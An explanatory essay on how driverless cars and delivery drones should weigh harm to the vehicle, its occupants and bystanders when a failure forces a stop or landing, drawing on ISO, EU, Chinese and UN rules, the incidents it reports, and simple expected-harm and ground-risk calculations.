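# How autonomous vehicles should rank harm to themselves, occupants and bystanders when failure cannot be avoided

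## The vehicle, the people aboard and the people outside

A driverless car or drone that breaks down mid-trip still has to stop or come down somewhere. Where, when and how fast it does so determine the danger to the vehicle, the people aboard and the people nearby. Any rule for making these choices ranks their safety against each other, whether or not its designers intended it to.

If the brakes of a driverless taxi slowly weaken while it carries two passengers along a busy road, the taxi can stop at once in its lane, where the driver behind may run into it. It can also continue for half a kilometre to a lay-by, but it would have to drive over a pedestrian crossing on the way, and its brakes may be worse by then.

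A delivery drone with nobody aboard might lose a motor over a town. It could try to fly home, which would save the drone and the parcel but take a damaged aircraft over several streets, or it could come down in the nearest car park. A similar failure happened on 20 November 2026 in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit, where an Amazon drone crashed just after making a delivery, as Jackson and Cooper (2026) reported in *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo*. The drone had struck a fibre-optic cable while climbing away and lost a propeller. It ended up on a neighbour's roof, tangled in power lines, and the electricity company briefly cut power to a nearby home to remove it, according to *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable* in The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents. Amazon reported no injuries.

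### Three interests, and some that sit beside them

Self-protection means keeping the vehicle and its cargo from damage or loss. Occupants are the people aboard. Bystanders are everyone outside whom the vehicle could hurt, including pedestrians, drivers of other cars and people in homes under a flight path.

Accident investigators already record harm to the vehicle, the people aboard and the people outside separately. In October 2025 a Jedsy delivery drone lost engine power and then control at Kesselsdorf in Germany. The notice from SUST (2026), the Swiss safety investigation board, has separate lines for crew, passengers, third parties, aircraft and ground. Crew and passengers are marked "n/a", third parties had no injuries, the aircraft was a total loss, and a roof had minor damage.

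Other people's property should be considered separately from the machine, because a drone's owner accepts the risk of losing it, while the owner of a roof it hits has agreed to no such risk. Damage to property can also spread well beyond the object hit. In 2022 a Wing delivery drone made a precautionary landing in Browns Plains, Queensland, and came to rest on power lines, cutting electricity to around 2,000 homes (DroneDJ, *Wing delivery drone lands on electrical lines, cutting power in Aussie town*, 2022). Cargo normally counts with the machine, since both can be replaced.

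Animals have no settled rank in the scheme, and the Swiss form has no line for them, but operators do encounter them. Wing had to ground its drones in Canberra for several months of the breeding season after ravens attacked them (DroneXL, 2022).

The interests to be ranked vary from trip to trip. Most drones carry nobody, so the ranking is only between the aircraft and the people below, with property somewhere in between. A robotaxi may carry passengers on one trip and nobody on the next. This matters because much engineering work treats the car and its passengers as a single interest. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) compares risk "from the AV's perspective" (AV stands for automated vehicle) with risk from the perspective of other road users. The AV's perspective covers harm to the vehicle, but the paper's example of a side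 impact compares the harm to the passengers in each car. Treating the two as one does little damage when a taxi is full, but a planner that kept the same number for an empty taxi would give bodywork the protection meant for people.

### The basic vocabulary

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that do all of the driving while switched on. The kind of driver assistance now common in private cars can steer and brake continuously but leaves the human "fully responsible for driving the vehicle", according to the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, which takes the wording from the standard SAE J3016. In an emergency, the person at the wheel ranks the possible harms unless an automated driving system is driving, in which case its software does.

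An automated driving system is designed to work only in certain conditions (roads, weather, speed, area), which make up its operational design domain. Fallback is what the system does when it can no longer continue the trip as planned. SAE J3016 calls for fallback when a failure affects driving performance or the vehicle leaves the design domain. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) set out these definitions in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) explains that the fallback can either hand the task to a human safety driver or start a manoeuvre that brings the car to a stable stop, called a minimal risk condition.

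Ordinary breakdowns are only some of the reasons for such a stop. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, collected nearly thirty, including hardware faults, software errors, a dead power supply, a lost radio link, flash ice, fog banks, missing lane markings and violent interference by passengers. They also have a category for events that the designers never considered.

The aircraft equivalent of an emergency stop is a forced landing, which a failure makes necessary and which usually takes place away from a prepared site. Unlike a car, an aircraft has to lose height as well as speed, so the outcome also depends on what is below it.

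### Expected harm

To compare such options, engineers need a quantity that covers both how likely an injury is and how bad it would be. Expected harm is the probability of an injury or death multiplied by its severity, summed over the people exposed. If person 1 suffers harm of severity s₁ with probability p₁, person 2 harm of severity s₂ with probability p₂, and so on, then

H = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …

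The following figures for the taxi are invented. A death counts as 1 and a serious injury as 0.1. Stopping in the lane carries a 2% chance of a rear-end crash that seriously injures both passengers and the driver behind, so each of the three contributes 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. Rolling on to the lay-by carries no danger except a 0.5% chance of killing one pedestrian at the crossing, which contributes 0.005 × 1 = 0.005.

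| Option | Harm to two passengers | Harm to bystanders | Total with two aboard | Total when empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane now | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| Roll on to the lay-by | 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

With two people aboard, rolling on has the lower total harm, though all of the remaining harm falls on someone who never got into the taxi. If the taxi is empty, with the same road and brakes, stopping at once has less than half the total harm of rolling on. The severity scale matters as much as the number of people aboard. If a serious injury counts as 0.05 instead of 0.1, stopping at once has the lower total in both cases. The total counts only harm to people, so anyone who wants to include the loss of the taxi has to add it separately and say how much weight it gets.

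The same collision also harms the people involved to different degrees. Tolksdorf and colleagues define risk as expected collision severity and point out that a cyclist who collides with a car suffers far worse than the people inside the car. A planner that assigns one severity to both sides of a crash will therefore understate the harm to the cyclist.

### Degraded control and the forced choice of a victim

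Public discussion tends to run together three situations that have little in common.

Some failures leave the vehicle fully controllable. A Waymo robotaxi has two complete braking systems, either of which can stop the car safely, and the second takes over if the main one fails, according to Let's Talk Self-Driving's *Waymo's Backup Systems*. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, describes a similar design in which the vehicle can still pull over, switch on its hazard lights and open the doors after a battery or power converter fault, EVMagz reported. A car in this state has lost its backup and should not drive on for long, but it can usually reach a good stopping place normally, so the ranking of interests hardly matters.

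Other failures leave partial control, as with the taxi with weakening brakes or a drone flying on its remaining propellers. Brettin and colleagues call a system "fail-degraded" if it still does its job safely but below its normal level, and "fail-unsafe" if a fault has pushed it out of any safe state. How much ability is enough depends on what the vehicle has to do next. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) distinguishes faults after which the car should keep driving in a reduced way from faults after which it only needs to reach a stop.

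Uncrewed aircraft vary widely in how much control remains after a failure. In February 2025 the engine of an uncrewed survey helicopter failed in Queensland, and its remote pilot landed it by autorotation, in which air rushing up through the rotor keeps it turning without engine power. The helicopter was badly damaged and nobody was hurt, according to an accident summary on the site of Carter Capner, an Australian law firm. That September the rear motor of another survey drone in the same state lost power, and the drone hit the ground and was written off (Aviation Safety Network's *Accident RPAS, Wednesday 3 September 2025* (2025)). When so little control remains, a ranking of interests cannot change the outcome, and only the route chosen earlier can protect anyone underneath.

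A vehicle whose brakes and steering work perfectly may also have to choose whom to hit when the danger comes from outside. Philosophers usually study this through trolley cases, thought experiments in which someone must pick who dies. Nyholm and Smids argued in 2016 that these cases are a poor match for real driving, because outcomes on the road are uncertain and the driver makes a series of decisions over time instead of one sudden choice between two options. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarises their argument.

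The few collisions that companies have described in detail, involving robotaxis that were working properly, bear them out. On 23 January 2026 a child stepped out from behind a tall SUV in Santa Monica, into the path of a Waymo car. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) gives the car's speed as about 17 mph before braking and under 6 mph at contact. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so the car had shed roughly seven eighths of it. Waymo told the federal regulator that the child had minor injuries, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. The company's account mentions no second person whom the car might have hit instead, so in that account the open question was how hard the car would hit the child.

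Degraded control is more like this than like a trolley case, but the vehicle's own abilities are also in doubt. A planner dealing with the weakening brakes has to estimate how fast they will fade, whether the driver behind is paying attention and whether anyone will be on the crossing, rather than compare one certain death with another.

### What "unavoidable" means

An unavoidable failure seldom makes harm unavoidable. If a motor stops and no software can restart it, for example, people may still escape injury. In June 2023, a delivery drone descending towards a customer's address in Balbriggan, near Dublin, hit a building. The impact triggered flight termination, a deliberate end to the flight, and a parachute opened. The drone came down in a clear area beside the building. It was substantially damaged, but investigators received no reports of injuries, according to the *Final Report* (2026)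 by the AAIU, Ireland's air accident investigation unit.

A handful of crashes without injuries is little evidence of how often drones hurt people. Amazon alone makes nearly 6,000 drone flights a day, according to its spokesperson (Slashdot's *Amazon Drone Crashes On Garage After Delivering Shampoo, Draws FAA Probe* (2026)), and at that volume even a very rare outcome will eventually occur. The cases do show that the decision is nearly always between uncertain risks, and the uncertainty can complicate the choice.

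On 7 March 2026 an empty Waymo stopped past the barrier arm at a railway crossing in Texas, short of the tracks, as a train went by. Waymo said the lights had only just begun to flash and the car could not have stopped before the arm without risking a rear-end collision (BGR's *Waymo Driverless Taxi Narrowly Avoids Disaster At Railroad Crossing*). The car had not malfunctioned, but its software still had to weigh the risk of being hit from behind against the risk of stopping closer to a train. Either choice would most likely have harmed no one.

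### Who sets the order, and when

A vehicle's designer largely ranks these interests before any failure, by choosing settings for ordinary driving. Tolksdorf and colleagues observe that balancing safety, travel efficiency and ethics now falls mainly to the designer. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) points out that planning a car's path distributes risk among road users, at least implicitly. The philosopher Patrick Lin argued in 2016 that following distance, the force of emergency braking and the room left for cyclists are moral choices of this kind, and that they matter more than rare dilemmas. Always keeping well back from the car in front, for example, helps protect the occupants of both cars if a part later fails.

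Companies then fix these settings in a software release. At Waymo, according to slides by Victor (2021), staff from many departments compare new software's performance with preset targets before it goes out to the fleet, and a safety board gives final approval. Amazon does something comparable for its drones. When one caught a propeller in an internet cable in Texas in November 2025, its motors shut down and it made a controlled descent (Air Freight News' *FAA probes Amazon after delivery drone snaps internet cable in Texas*). Amazon called this a "safe contingent landing" and said the procedure is part of each drone's mission profile (Washington Examiner's *FAA investigating Amazon after drone cuts internet cable*). The company had therefore set the response before takeoff, without knowing what the drone would hit.

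Operators have a smaller but real share. They choose routes and hours, which determine who is below or beside the vehicle when something breaks, and some have staff keep watch. Wing told DroneXL that its staff monitor its automated flights and can take control. On the road, a remote operator may have to decide whether a stranded car should stay where it is or move on. Kröger and Brettin doubt that people will do this reliably, because the operator may go from idleness to a demanding task within moments, perhaps with several vehicles to look after and incomplete data about each.

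Regulators limit the choices everyone else can make, and their approaches differ. In Europe an authority must approve each type of automated vehicle against strict requirements, while in the United States manufacturers assess themselves and publish safety reports voluntarily, according to Kröger and Brettin. Rules about equipment can also affect how harms are ranked. In June 2026 the US Department of Transportation proposed letting automated vehicles operate without a physical brake pedal, according to Hawkins (2026), in *After 3,900 Waymo Recalls, The US Suggests Removing Brake Requirements For Robotaxis*. A passenger in such a car could not override the software by pressing the brake, so only the designer's ranking of interests would apply. American drone delivery firms are expanding ahead of the Federal Aviation Administration's Part 108 rule, which covers flights beyond the operator's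 sight (Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans*).

When a failure happens, the software estimates how many people are aboard, how much braking is left and whether the car park below is empty. It then applies an order of priorities that people chose months earlier, often without writing it down as a ranking.

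## How a failing road vehicle decides where to stop

A driverless car that cannot finish its trip usually has to brake in a straight line, slow down while following its lane, or steer for the shoulder, a lay-by or the next exit. Most of the rules that standards bodies and regulators have written to guide this choice are based on the idea of "minimal risk".

### Minimal is a comparison

A failing car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition. The engineering society SAE defines this condition in its standard J3016 as a stable, stopped condition to which a user or an automated driving system may bring the vehicle "in order to reduce the risk of a crash" when the trip cannot or should not continue. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) uses the same definition.

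Reducing a risk only means making it lower than if the car had kept driving. A car that stops just past a blind bend at night may meet the definition if driving further would have been worse, even though its passengers may still be in serious danger.

Engineers who work on faults in vehicle electronics use a stricter term, "safe state", for a mode of operation without an unreasonable level of risk. Stolte and colleagues distinguish the two ideas in their taxonomy of fault tolerance, and Brettin and colleagues apply the distinction to remotely operated vehicles.

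The taxi with weakening brakes shows the difference between a minimal-risk option and a safe state. With two passengers aboard, stopping in the lane had an expected harm of 0.006 and rolling on to the lay-by 0.005. If a regulator treated anything above 0.001 as unreasonable, neither option would lead to a safe state, but the lay-by would still be the minimal-risk option. If the steering also failed and the taxi could not reach the lay-by, stopping in the lane would become the minimal-risk option, even though it would be no safer than before.

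Lawmakers sometimes treat a "safe condition" and a "minimal risk condition" as the same thing. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) defines the manoeuvre as one that stops the vehicle "in a safe condition (i.e. minimal risk conditions)".

### The three stops in ISO 23793

ISO's 2024 standard on minimal risk manoeuvres covers light vehicles at SAE Levels 3 to 5. A Level 3 car drives itself but may ask a person to take over, while Level 4 and 5 cars must handle the fallback themselves. The manoeuvre can begin when something fails, when the car leaves its design domain, or when the person in a Level 3 car ignores a request to take over.

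The software then selects a type of stop, carries it out and holds the car still. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the system cannot return to normal driving on its own. Collision avoidance keeps running separately, so a car on its way to the shoulder should still brake for a cyclist.

ISO tells designers to stop the car "in the safest achievable way", which may mean braking more gently than the car can. The manoeuvre may also break traffic rules if that lowers the risk. ISO gives the example of stopping in a lane open to traffic.

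The simplest type is the straight stop (type 1), in which the car mainly brakes. In an in-lane stop (type 2), it also steers to stay between the lane markings. In a road shoulder stop (type 3), it moves out of traffic. The 2024 standard has detailed requirements and tests only for types 1 and 2. In August 2024, ISO registered a project for a second part, with requirements and test procedures for type 3.

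The choice of stop depends on the state of the vehicle and the traffic around it. ISO gives principles for this choice rather than an algorithm. In practice, faults rule out the more demanding options first. Reaching the shoulder takes working brakes and steering, enough power to get there, and sensors that can see beside and behind the car. An in-lane stop doesn't need the side view, but the system still has to find the lane. If the cameras and the steering have both failed, only the straight stop remains. The framework also allows the system to change the type of stop during the manoeuvre if a second part fails or a parked lorry is blocking the shoulder.

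Some failures are so severe that the automated driving system can no longer control the vehicle or choose where it stops. For these cases, ISO describes a separate "failure mitigation strategy", a simpler function of the vehicle itself that brings it to a controlled stop in its path.

The standard does not specify when the manoeuvre should start or how to detect failures. ISO says this is because very many events can trigger a stop and the industry has no general agreement on how to classify them. The planned part on shoulder stops also leaves these out.

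This is a large omission because the moment a car begins its stop can determine who is put at risk. A car that reacts to the first sign of a steering fault may still have a lay-by ahead and enough control to reach it. If its software waits to confirm the fault, the car may pass the lay-by and have to stop in its own lane. Reacting early also has a drawback, since a false alarm needlessly stops a working car at the roadside or in the way of traffic. Two manufacturers could follow ISO's principles for choosing a stop and still put different people at risk if they require different levels of evidence of a fault before the car begins to stop.

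### The European stopping rule

The European Commission's rules for approving fully automated vehicles are more specific about how the car should slow down. It must come to a full standstill "in the safest possible place", taking account of the surrounding traffic and the road, and should aim for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s². It may brake harder if the driving system or the vehicle has a severe failure. If the fault affects the brakes or steering, the car must allow for their remaining performance when it stops.

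A car travelling at speed v with constant deceleration a stops in time t = v/a and distance d = v²/(2a). At 4 m/s², a car travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) takes about 7 seconds and 96 metres to stop. From 50 km/h, it takes about 3.5 seconds and 24 metres.

The braking limit mainly protects people in the vehicles behind, and it also protects the car's own occupants from being hit from behind. Suppose a driver following at 100 km/h with a gap of two seconds (56 metres) takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², needing 106 metres in total to stop. If the automated car ahead brakes at 4 m/s², the follower stops about 46 metres behind it. If the automated car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in only 48 metres, and the follower hits it at roughly 18 km/h. A less attentive driver would hit it at a much higher speed.

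Gentle braking can be the wrong choice when the danger is ahead. The failing car travels 48 metres further at the lower braking rate, possibly with poor steering or failed sensors, endangering anyone on that stretch of road. To shorten that distance, the exception for severe failures lets the manufacturer accept a greater risk of the car being hit from behind. The regulation's list of definitions does not include "severe failure", so the manufacturer has to propose which failures count as severe and the approval authority has to judge the proposal.

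For vehicles carrying passengers who are standing or not wearing seat belts, the Commission sets a lower maximum of 2.4 m/s² for braking and cornering combined in normal driving, unless traffic rules provide otherwise. It accepts that emergencies may justify exceeding this. A shuttle bus that kept to 2.4 m/s² from 50 km/h would need about 40 metres to stop instead of 24, so someone has to decide whether stopping 16 metres sooner is worth the risk of passengers falling.

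The word "safest" does not specify whose safety counts, but another clause in the same annex prohibits manufacturers from ranking people outside the vehicle below those inside. Passengers must be able to request the manoeuvre, and automatic doors must unlock in an emergency once it is safe.

After the vehicle stops, an operator on board or at a remote desk may ask the system to move it to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h, if it can do so safely. Otherwise, the vehicle may move again only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop has gone.

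The European Commission left these duties unchanged when it amended the law in March 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds rules for cars that park themselves. These cars may travel at no more than 30 km/h and must go straight to the minimal risk condition if they detect damage or misuse. From 30 km/h, a car braking at 4 m/s² stops in under nine metres, so exactly where it stops usually matters much less than on a motorway.

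China's new standard is more specific than Europe's about which stopping places to prefer. Under GB 44721:2026, which the government published in July 2026, a Level 3 car should aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. For Level 4 vehicles, the choice between a safe area, the roadside and the current lane depends on how severe the failure is. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

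### Who is exposed at each stopping place

Each type of stop shifts the danger to different people.

| Manoeuvre | What has to work | Who is most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Brakes | Occupants and following drivers; on a bend, also people beside the lane |
| In-lane stop | Brakes, steering, lane detection | Occupants and following drivers |
| Road shoulder stop | All of these, plus a view to the side and rear and enough power to get there | Drivers in the lanes it crosses, people on the shoulder, and patients whose ambulance needs it |

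A car that stops in a straight line can leave its lane if the road curves. On a bend of radius R, it drifts sideways by about d²/(2R) over a distance d. On a motorway bend with a radius of 800 metres, a car that takes 96 metres to stop drifts nearly 6 metres, which is more than the width of a lane. A car stopping from 50 km/h on the same bend drifts less than half a metre. A car that has lost its steering at high speed may therefore protect more people by braking hard than by braking at a comfortable rate.

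A car that stops in its lane is a danger for as long as it stays there. Who suffers most depends largely on what hits it. In a collision with a lorry, the car's passengers will probably suffer most, but in a collision with a motorcycle, the motorcyclist probably will.

Moving to the shoulder takes the car out of traffic but can endanger other people. The car may have to cross a lane or two while slowing down, and a stranded motorist may already be standing on the shoulder. ISO also defines the shoulder partly as a way for emergency vehicles to bypass congestion. A car parked there can delay an ambulance, which may harm a patient several kilometres away whom the car's sensors could not detect. A car that blocks the only lane of a city street can cause the same delay. An expected-harm sum that covers only the people near the car will leave out this harm.

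### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, with support from China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, among others (UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*). The rules come in two texts because countries belong to two treaties. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement, and draft UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals.

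Neither text yet binds carmakers directly. The United Nations (2026) sent Regulation No. 185 to the treaty's members on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will be adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force sooner, within about a month. The global regulation works through national law. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start adopting some or all of such a text, and must explain in writing if it finds that it cannot.

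The UN texts use "mitigated risk condition" where older rules use "minimal risk condition". Editors were still making the change in the final drafts. In one table of the global regulation, they replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", in an edit that also settled a deceleration threshold of 4 m/s² (UNECE's *ADS*; UNECE is the UN commission that hosts the forum). The new term implies only that the risk has fallen, not that nothing better was available. It is arguably a more accurate description of a car stopped in a live lane, though it also requires less of the manufacturer.

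The rules deal mainly with when a vehicle must fall back, and are much less specific about how and where it should stop. A British discussion paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists the reasons for falling back as collisions, faults, leaving the design domain, a remote command to shut down, and a failed handover to a human. Text proposed in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* explains that the driving requirements set out when a vehicle must fall back, but not how it should do so or what the end state should be. The vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, but the examples range from stopping in the lane or on the shoulder to leaving the highway or driving to the nearest parking spot.

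Those end states affect people nearby very differently, and the UN groups are still working out when each is acceptable. They dropped one explanatory paragraph because they had not fully worked out how fallback would differ between systems that rely on a human to take over and systems that do not (UNECE's *ADS* (2026)). SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) holds both kinds to the same standard, under which a vehicle that has left its design domain must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules. Canada has since proposed listing lane, shoulder and parking spot as possible resting positions, and requiring the system to select an end state as well as try to reach it.

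The looseness partly reflects how the rules work. According to the session notes in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), Japan's representative told the World Forum in March that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The manufacturer therefore has to justify its choice of stopping places in the safety case, and regulators learn from what happens on the road.

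That only works if manufacturers report the relevant stops to regulators. The rules require them to report a failure to achieve a mitigated risk condition when one was necessary. In April, SAE's *ADS* (2026) pointed out that the text does not require a report if the car achieves the condition in an unsafe place, and that the regulation does not define an unsafe stopping place. The text also does not require a report when conflicts with other traffic arise during the condition. GlobalAutoRegs records that in July the working group removed the wording about stopping places from its draft guidance on such failures. The group left the case in which the chosen spot contributes to a later collision for the next phase.

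Serious crashes will probably still be reported, because the draft has separate reporting thresholds for injuries that need medical attention and vehicles that need towing. The stops most likely to go unreported are those in which a car stood somewhere dangerous but was not hit, and regulators could learn from these before anyone gets hurt. SAE fairly objects that manufacturers cannot report against an undefined category, but regulators could solve this by asking for the location and duration of every stop a failing vehicle makes, which requires no judgement about safety.

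The guidance could be adopted in March 2027 (UNECE, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026), and the group handling the second phase has until January 2029 to deliver its draft amendments.

### San Francisco, October 2023: a pedestrian under the car

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

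Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The law firm's January 2024 report includes a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which found that the car's software detected a collision but misclassified it as a side impact. The car was programmed to move out of the lane after a side impact. Exponent judged that an alert human driver would have realised the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

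California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a similar collision.

Pulling over is a sensible response to a scraped door, because it lowers the risk to following drivers and to anyone aboard. It went wrong here because the software had not detected the person under the car. Even a rule that ranked bystanders above everything else would not have protected her, because the comparison left out her injuries. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated vehicle safety, argues that seeking a minimal risk condition is an inadequate strategy in complex situations like this one. He also argues that overly aggressive automation after the collision made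 matters worse.

Based on the taxi figures, a car should stay still even if there is only a small chance that someone is trapped underneath. Suppose that moving removes all the expected harm of staying in the lane (0.006 with two passengers, 0.002 with none) but kills anyone underneath. Moving is then worse if the chance that someone is there exceeds 0.6%, or 0.2% if the taxi is empty. Few systems could rule out a trapped person with that much confidence just after hitting something they had failed to identify.

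Written rules differ on where a vehicle should stop after an accident. The European Commission requires the system to aim to stop and to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. The vehicle could comply by stopping on the spot or by trying to reach the roadside. The draft global regulation that NHTSA published for comment in January 2026 was clearer, and would have required the vehicle to remain stationary unless a road safety agent directed it to move. Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents US carmakers, objected that this requirement seems to depend on help being immediately available, when response times vary widely.

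The objection has some force on a fast rural road, where a car with passengers might stand in the lane for half an hour after a minor bump. But a rule to stay put still works when the software has misunderstood the crash, an advantage the Alliance's comment does not address. Cruise's system chose between staying and moving based on a classification that turned out to be wrong. A reasonable compromise would be for the car to stay still by default and let a person move it once someone has confirmed that the space underneath is clear. NHTSA may take its own position, since it has listed behaviour after a crash as a possible chapter of its new voluntary guidance. It is taking comments on the guidance until July 2027.

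### San Francisco, December 2025: stopped cars in a blackout

The vehicles in the second San Francisco case were working normally. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to around 130,000 customers and put traffic lights out across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm the situation first. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and some cars stood in live traffic lanes and at junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended its service. It later said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, admitted that the delays had added to congestion, and announced a software update to give the cars more information about power cuts.

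These stops were probably not minimal risk manoeuvres. ISO reserves the term for a system that can no longer continue driving, and excludes temporary stops made within the design domain. A car waiting for an answer might start again at any moment, so it could stand in a junction for several minutes without its software having to look for a better place to stop. The classification makes no difference to how much the car obstructs the drivers behind it or a fire engine trying to get past.

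The blackout also showed that a manufacturer would underestimate the danger if it calculated the expected harm of each stop separately. One robotaxi that waits at a junction for a minute adds very little risk, and waiting may be the right choice for that car. But when a city loses its traffic lights, dozens can stop at once because they share the same software and remote staff, and together they can block the routes that emergency services need.

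One remedy is to limit how long the car can wait for an answer. Once the limit passes, the car must treat the missing answer as a failure and move out of the way if it can. The UN groups may eventually adopt such a limit. In October 2026, Britain suggested possible new requirements for what a vehicle should do when expected remote support does not arrive, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Should there be a floor?

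The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has proposed a minimum standard for what counts as minimal risk, so that some stops would not qualify however bad the alternatives were.

A purely relative standard allows a car to meet the definition of a minimal risk condition even when its design has limited it to poor stopping places. If a manufacturer leaves out backup steering or rear-facing sensors, the car will have fewer places to stop after a fault. Braking to a halt in the middle lane of a motorway may then be its best remaining option, which satisfies the definition just as reaching the shoulder would for a better-equipped car. The cheaper design nevertheless exposes its passengers and the drivers behind to more danger.

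Carmakers have reasons to resist a fixed minimum. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants regulators to define safety objectives and let manufacturers decide how to meet them. It objects to the UN requirement that a system drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", because there is no agreed way to measure that. A fixed list of forbidden stopping places could also do harm, because a car with failing brakes might pass a forbidden place to reach a permitted one and become more dangerous the farther it travels.

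This last objection is a good one, but it applies much more to the choice in the moment than to the design of the car. Regulators could require that a vehicle keep enough braking, steering and sensing after any single fault to leave a live lane on the roads where it operates. They could then let the software choose the least harmful place to stop when something worse happens. China's preference for the roadside, with an exception for severe failures, is fairly close to this, though it concerns where the car stops rather than which parts must keep working.

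A minimum requirement of this kind would cost money and might keep some vehicles off fast roads until they had better backups. It would not have helped the woman under the Cruise taxi, because the taxi could still steer and brake, and it would not have cleared the junctions in the blackout. Those cases call for the rules on staying still after a collision and on unanswered requests for help.

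## When a drone should be sacrificed to protect people

Nobody is aboard a delivery drone, so when one fails, the only trade-off is between the drone with its parcel and the people below. Almost everyone would put the people first, but it is harder to tell when sacrificing the drone would make them safer.

### The argument for giving up the aircraft

An operator should sacrifice a drone whenever doing so lowers the risk to people. People matter more than property, so no drone or parcel justifies a serious risk to someone's life. The operator also chose to fly and earns money from it, while the people underneath had no say and probably don't know the drone is there.

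Without the premise about consent, a simple cost-benefit calculation can favour endangering people to save a drone. Suppose a failing drone is over a field, where coming down would wreck it, and its base is on the far side of a town. Flying home adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone. The US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at nearly $14 million when it assesses safety rules, so the extra risk is valued at about $14,000. If the drone is worth $50,000, the calculation favours flying home.

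That calculation already values a life at more than 250 times the drone, so it is consistent with the idea that people matter more than property. But it leaves out that the operator would be risking strangers' lives to save its own drone, which it can insure, and that no payment can compensate a person who dies.

If townspeople enjoy drone deliveries and already put up with similar risks from vans, that may be a reason to let working drones fly over the town, but it doesn't show that they accept extra danger so that a company can recover a broken one.

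Taken literally, though, the conclusion would ban drone delivery, since keeping every drone on the ground always lowers the risk to people. It makes sense only once someone has decided how much risk ordinary flights may impose. It can then guide what a drone does when something breaks.

### When saving the aircraft also saves people

Protecting a drone often protects bystanders too, because the drone needs working motors, battery and sensors both to get home and to avoid people. A simple model of ground risk shows when protecting the drone conflicts with protecting bystanders.

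Pilko (2023), in *UAS Ground Risk Model Summary*, estimates the danger by multiplying three probabilities:

P(death) = P(loss of control) × P(striking someone) × P(that person dies)

The chance of striking someone is roughly the number of people per square metre multiplied by the "lethal area", the patch of ground where a person would be in the drone's way. For a person of height h and radius r, and a drone of radius R that comes down at angle θ to the ground,

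lethal area = 2h(r + R)/tan θ + π(r + R)²

Pilko takes a person's height, h, as 1.8 metres and radius, r, as a generous 1 metre. A drone 1 metre across then has a lethal area of 7 m² if it drops vertically, 12.5 m² if it descends at 45° and 22 m² in a shallow 20° glide. The shallow glide may damage the drone less, but it sweeps about three times as much ground as a vertical fall. Whether a person in that area dies depends on the energy of the impact and any shelter overhead.

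Now suppose a damaged drone can either drop where it is or fly on to an empty landing place, with a probability q of losing control on the way. If a crash would be equally deadly anywhere, dropping at once is safer only when

q > (people per km² here) / (people per km² along the route)

If the drone is over a field with 20 people per square kilometre, and a town with 4,000 per square kilometre lies between it and its base, the ratio is 0.005. The operator should give up the drone if the chance of losing control over the town exceeds 0.5%. If the drone is over the town and the field lies ahead, the ratio is 1, so flying on is better unless the drone is certain to crash. Cutting its power over the town would destroy the drone and put people in more danger than flying on.

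The weak point of this rule is q, the chance that the drone will lose control. A damaged drone's software has to estimate q from a few seconds of unusual data. A company that assumes a low value will recover more of its aircraft, but the people underneath bear the risk if the value is too low. When a drone is already over empty ground, its software should therefore assume that q is high.

Flight termination can also hurt people. If we ignore air resistance, a 10 kg drone that falls from 100 metres hits the ground at about 160 km/h with nearly 10,000 joules of energy. Its battery may catch fire, and its cargo may be heavy or toxic.

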